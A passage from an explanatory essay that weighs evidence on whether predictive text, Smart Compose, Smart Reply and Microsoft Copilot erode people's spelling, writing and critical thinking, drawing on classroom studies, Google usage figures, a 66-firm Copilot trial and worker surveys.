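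This gives the critics only limited support, because the pupils had chosen whether to use predictive text, and weak spellers have more reason to want it. Following people for a year helps only if it shows that the users' spelling declined from its starting point, and a difference in the number of errors doesn't show that. If predictive text damaged spelling generally, we might also expect similar differences in the other age groups, but Waldron and colleagues highlight the extra errors only among secondary pupils.

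Findings about one type of predictive text may not hold for another. T9 users still needed to know roughly how to spell a word, whereas a suggestion bar can supply it after one letter or none.

Experiments with pupils who have severe writing difficulties offer a cleaner comparison, because researchers decided when the pupils had the tool. Charles MacArthur's 1998 article *From Illegible to Understandable*, on LD OnLine, describes five pupils aged nine and ten who exchanged written messages with their teacher. They began with an ordinary word processor, then used one that suggested words from a list and read text aloud, and later went back to the ordinary one.

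One of the five pupils, a nine-year-old named Thomas, had plenty to say but often spelled so poorly that neither he nor his teacher could read his writing. The suggestions let him click on a word after typing its first letter or two. With them, he wrote, "I can almost catch a frog. I see tiny tadpoles." Four of the pupils had spelled between 42 and 75 percent of their words correctly with the ordinary word processor, and all four rose to between 90 and 100 percent with the one that suggested words.

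When the help ended, the participants' spelling returned to its earlier level, so the tool had neither taught them to spell nor made their spelling worse. A sharp drop after a tool is removed can simply mean that the help has stopped. To show erosion, researchers would have to find that people did worse than before they had the tool, or worse than similar people who never had it.

MacArthur's study of five children is too small to support a general conclusion, and it can't separate the effect of word prediction from that of hearing the text read aloud. The pupils also had much more to gain than a fluent adult. Their word list was small and closely matched to their topics. MacArthur mentions another study, still under analysis at the time, in which pupils had more trouble with larger dictionaries.

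LD OnLine's article also gives a reason to doubt that word prediction frees attention. MacArthur argues that it places a substantial burden on working memory because the writer has to deal with spelling while composing, whereas a spell-checker lets the writer leave errors until later. He therefore recommends prediction mainly for children whose spelling is too poor for a spell-checker to correct, and expects most others to do better with the checker. For Thomas, the extra burden was worth it because the alternative was dictating to an adult.

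*The Effectiveness of Assistive Technologies for Children With Special Needs* (Maor and Currie, 2011) reviewed 15 studies of word prediction, text-to-speech and other tools, and most of the results were positive. But help for a disabled pupil has a different purpose from a writing lesson. The IRIS Center's *Accommodations Toolkit* recommends that pupils have word prediction in lessons as well as in assessments, so that unfamiliar software doesn't confuse them. If a pupil will always have the tool, being able to express what they mean with it matters more than how well they write without it.

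### Drafting tools, phrase suggestions and the missing long-term study

The experiments on essays and cover letters used AI that could write, rewrite or explain whole texts. They are relevant to Gmail's Help me write, but even there the match is imperfect, because people use it to finish an email, not to learn about gene editing. The results depend heavily on how people use the AI's text. They may learn a better way to organise a message if they read a good draft closely, but probably won't if they send it unread.

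Neither the benefits nor the harms carry over easily to phrase suggestions. Participants in Lira and colleagues' study learned from complete, well-organised letters, which Smart Compose never shows its users. Phrase suggestions also leave users more writing to practise. In Buschek and colleagues' email experiment, people who saw one suggestion at a time still composed about two thirds of each message themselves. If phrase suggestions reduce practice, they probably reduce it less per email than a tool that writes the whole message.

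Very little research has tested people's own writing after they have used suggestions. Dhillon and colleagues reported a drop in quality, but the suggestions were whole paragraphs, and tiredness could explain the drop. Hohenstein and colleagues found that reply suggestions barely affect the tone of what people type themselves within a single conversation. That doesn't show whether months of use would affect someone's ability to explain a decision.

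No published study appears to have followed email users for months and then tested how well they write without suggestions. Kosmyna and colleagues' study lasted four months but involved only a few essays, and Waldron and colleagues' year-long study concerned phones and spelling. Researchers could run such a study by testing volunteers' unaided writing, switching Smart Compose off for a randomly chosen half, and testing everyone again without it several months later. The test would need to include messages like Maria's refusal, where the writer has to work out a reason, because someone who had lost some of that ability could still confirm an appointment.

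Smart Compose has been available since 2018, so many volunteers would already have used it for years. Switching it off would show whether they recover a skill they had lost, which may take longer than losing it. To observe the loss, researchers would need people who are new to the tool, and they are increasingly likely to be children who have never written email without it.

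## Email tools in daily use: workplace trials, usage data and surveys

Google and Microsoft can count every suggestion their users accept, over years of ordinary email. Higgs and colleagues noted in 2021 that "industry gatekeepers" often hold such data and have little obligation to share them. Researchers therefore had little evidence of how much people used suggestions on their phones, or of whether laboratory findings held in daily life. Researchers can get around this with a phone keyboard that records free typing, like the one Buschek and two colleagues built in 2018. According to Higgs and colleagues, people using that keyboard accepted suggestions to different extents in messaging, email and social media apps.

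### What Google has counted

By 2016, people were using Smart Reply for 10 percent of the replies they sent from phones in Inbox, a Google email app at the time. Kannan and colleagues also found that people didn't just tap the first of the three suggestions. The first accounted for 45 percent of choices, the second for 35 percent and the third for 20 percent. The third was usually included for variety, and was often a refusal that the engineers had added.

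In another test, the engineers switched off the rules that kept the three suggestions different from one another. People's use of suggestions fell by only about 7.5 percent, although they would often have seen three versions of the same answer. Perhaps most of them had wanted to give that answer anyway, or perhaps they accepted it because it was there, as critics would expect. We can't tell which from a count of taps.

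In a sample of 10 million short replies that people had written themselves, more than 40 percent occurred only once. Smart Reply's users sent about 4,100 different suggestions a day, which the engineers had sorted into 313 meanings. Much of the lost variety in wording is trivial, since the engineers counted "Ha ha", "lol" and "Oh that's funny!" as one meaning.

Chen and colleagues reported in 2019 that Gmail's Smart Compose saved users more than a billion characters of typing each week. Gmail had more than 1.5 billion users at the time, so this comes to less than one character per user per week. Many of them didn't have the feature yet, but even if only 100 million people used it, each would have saved about ten characters a week, the length of "Thank you!" At that rate, Smart Compose could hardly have changed how the average user thinks, though a few heavy users may account for most of the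 total.

The number of characters saved is also a poor guide to what a writer has left out. Maria saves 37 characters and loses nothing by accepting "let me know if you have any questions". Accepting "I have a prior commitment" in her refusal to Tom saves only 25, but she may never work out her real objection. The total also excludes suggestions that people read and rejected, which can still interrupt a thought or change the subject. Kannan and colleagues thought it could be worth showing suggestions slightly too often, because an unused one does the user little harm. The recordings of writers at work make that doubtful for suggestions that appear mid-sentence, although a row of replies below a message is easier to ignore.

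Newer announcements include even less information about use. When Google extended "Help me write" to all adult Workspace users in November 2026, it did not say how many people used the tool.

### A trial of Copilot at 66 companies

Microsoft has released much more detailed data, from a randomised trial of its Copilot assistant in Outlook, Word and Teams. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Each firm chose a pool of workers, and about half of them, picked at random, received a Copilot licence. They could use Copilot as much or as little as they liked for up to six months. In Outlook, it could summarise conversations, pick out emails that needed an answer, find information in old messages and draft new ones.

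Workers had been spending an average of 11.7 hours a week on email. A licence reduced this by 1.3 hours, with a margin of error from about 0.9 to 1.7. Many people barely used Copilot, however. The average licence holder used it in 41 percent of the weeks, and a tenth never did. The researchers therefore also estimated the effect on regular users, meaning people who used it in at least half of the weeks. In simplified form, the calculation is

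effect on regular users = effect of a licence / increase in the share of regular users.

The estimated saving for regular users was 3.6 hours a week, or 31 percent, which implies that the licences raised the share of regular users by about 36 percentage points. This estimate is based on the assumption that only regular users saved time. Someone who used Copilot in a third of the weeks probably saved some time too, so 3.6 hours may well be too high. The 1.3-hour estimate doesn't depend on that assumption.

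| Weekly measure | Before the trial | Effect of a licence | Estimated effect on regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on email | 11.7 hours | −1.3 hours | −3.6 hours |
| Time on email outside usual working hours | 2.2 hours | −0.3 hours | −0.8 hours |
| Working time in blocks of at least 30 minutes without Outlook | 26.2 hours | +1.4 hours | +4.0 hours |
| Email conversations answered | 13.6 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
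| Time in Teams meetings | 5.2 hours | +0.1 hours | +0.2 hours |
| Time in Word | 1.6 hours | +0.1 hours | +0.2 hours |
| Word documents completed | 0.76 | +0.03 | +0.07 |

The changes in the last four rows could be due to chance, so Copilot users answered about as many conversations as before. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues' *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), an earlier analysis of 56 firms in the same trial, found a statistically significant drop, but only from 13.5 to 13.3 conversations a week. Neither analysis shows whether people started more conversations or wrote longer messages.

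Three of the four researchers behind the later analysis worked for Microsoft, whose marketing team recruited the firms. The researchers still reported several results that do little to promote Copilot, such as no effect on time spent in meetings.

### Less time on email, or less time writing it?

Copilot is unlikely to have saved people an hour or more of writing each week, given how the researchers measured time. They had no direct record of writing time, so they estimated time on email from when people opened emails to read them. If someone opened another email within 15 minutes, the researchers counted the whole interval as time on email.

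Suppose Maria reads three emails for a minute each, at 10:00, 10:12 and 10:24. Under this rule, she has spent 25 minutes on email, whatever she was doing in between. If a Copilot summary saves her from opening the 10:12 email, the gap between the other two is longer than 15 minutes, so her total drops to two minutes. Her measured email time falls by 23 minutes, although she saved only one minute of reading.

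Few cases will be that extreme, but other measurements also suggest that the 1.3 hours contains something besides faster writing. The earlier analysis timed how long people had emails open to read. They spent 2.8 hours a week on this, and a licence saved them 12 minutes. For writing, complete drafts saved the participants in Fu and colleagues' experiment about 2.6 minutes per reply. If the workers in the trial had saved that much on all 13.6 conversations they answered each week, they would have gained another 36 minutes:

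12 minutes of reading + 36 minutes of writing = 48 minutes, compared with a measured saving of 77 minutes.

The comparison is rough because the count of conversations leaves out emails that people sent without first receiving one. But assuming that Copilot drafted every reply overstates its use, since the average licence holder didn't use it at all in more than half of the weeks. Less writing probably accounts for only a small part of the result.

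The trial therefore gives either side weaker evidence about drafting than its headline suggests. If people mostly used Copilot to read less, they may have composed their replies much as before. But what people read also affects what they decide to say. A summary of Tom's email might include his request that Maria present some results but omit the remark about the survey that would have reminded her why she shouldn't.

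### Where the saved time went

The trial gives only limited support to defenders' prediction that people will spend the time these tools save on better work. Almost a quarter of the time saved was outside the workers' usual hours, so some of them got back part of an evening, which is a benefit but doesn't involve thinking harder about work.

During the working day, licence holders gained 1.4 hours a week in blocks of at least half an hour without Outlook. Dillon and colleagues call this "concentration time", but that term is too strong, because the blocks can include meetings, lunch or reading the news. The researchers identified the blocks from the same Outlook records they used to measure email time, so part of the gain is the fall in email time counted again.

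It also wasn't clear where those hours went. Time in meetings and in Word barely changed, and people completed about as many documents. They did finish co-written documents about 42 hours sooner, out of an average of 288. These are calendar hours from the first edit until the document was nearly complete, so a colleague's quicker reply would shorten them as much as better concentration would. The researchers couldn't see the content of any email or document, so they couldn't tell whether anyone's work improved.

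In the earlier analysis, people with a licence replied 18 minutes sooner after first opening an email, a cut of 4 percent in an average interval of almost eight hours. Critics might give this finding more weight, because second thoughts occur between reading a request and answering it, and Maria might need that time to find her objection. But people presumably spent most of the interval on other things or asleep, and the cut could come from better sorting of the inbox without any loss of reflection. The later analysis timed replies from when an email arrived and found a change small enough to be due to chance.

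In a British government trial of Copilot, 72 percent of users were satisfied or very satisfied, and people reported saving 1.3 hours on a drafting task, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK*. But the evaluation found no evidence that productivity had risen. The saved time may have gone into other work that the evaluation didn't capture, or gone unused. Users may also have overestimated the savings, since the evaluation relied partly on staff diaries and interviews.

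The Copilot trial also took place when few people had such tools. Only about one in nine of a typical participant's close colleagues had a licence. Dillon and colleagues cite a representative survey in which 24 percent of American workers used generative AI at work by August 2024. By January 2026 about half reported using AI, according to *Humans in the Loop* (2026). The two surveys may have asked different questions, and neither measures how many people let AI write their email. But if most of an office can produce a polished message in seconds, people may send more of them, and the time Maria saves on writing could go into reading what her colleagues' software has written. The trial couldn't have detected this effect because almost everyone else still wrote unaided.

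### What workers report about their own thinking

Usage records can't show how much thought people put into their writing, so Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed knowledge workers, people whose jobs mainly involve handling information, about using generative AI at work for *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025). *Who Thinks First?* (2026) summarises the results: people with more confidence in the AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. Those with more confidence in their own abilities reported more effort, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that they continued to scrutinise the AI's output.

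Workers also said they put less effort into gathering information and more into verifying what the AI gave them. They described fitting the AI's answers into their work instead of solving problems themselves. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes this as a shift from "doing" to "overseeing".

This complicates the critics' claim, because checking a draft is also thinking, similar to the reactive writing that Bhat and colleagues described. If Maria checks a drafted refusal, she should catch a false excuse, but she is less likely to notice that the draft should have offered Tom the budget presentation, because that offer isn't on the screen. Checking also doesn't reliably catch errors that are in the draft. *Who Thinks First?* cites an experiment in which knowledge workers using AI were more likely to give incorrect solutions to a problem beyond the system's abilities.

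Lee and colleagues' results depend on people's reports of their own effort, which can be wrong in the same way as estimates of time saved. Judging how critically you have thought is probably harder than judging how many minutes have passed. A task may also feel easier because the tedious part is gone, even if the person thinks as hard as ever about the rest. Self-reports could also understate any loss of thinking, because people can't report an idea that never occurred to them.

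The association with confidence also has several possible explanations. Trust in the AI may make people careless, as critics worry. People who dislike checking may also talk themselves into trusting the AI as an excuse for thinking less. Or the task may affect both how much people trust the AI and how much they think. Suppose Maria uses a drafting tool to confirm eight appointments and refuse two requests. She trusts it with the confirmations and hardly thinks about them, but she distrusts its refusals and checks them carefully. Her survey answers would link confidence in AI with less critical thinking, even if she gave each email as much thought as she would have without the tool.

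Researchers would have to vary people's confidence, or the tool itself, to tell these explanations apart. *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (2025), which came out of a workshop on tools for thought, says experiments are still needed to establish what causes changes in critical thinking. These could focus on the concern raised in *Who Thinks First?*, which is about people handing over ideas or judgements before they have formed their own position, rather than about offloading in general.
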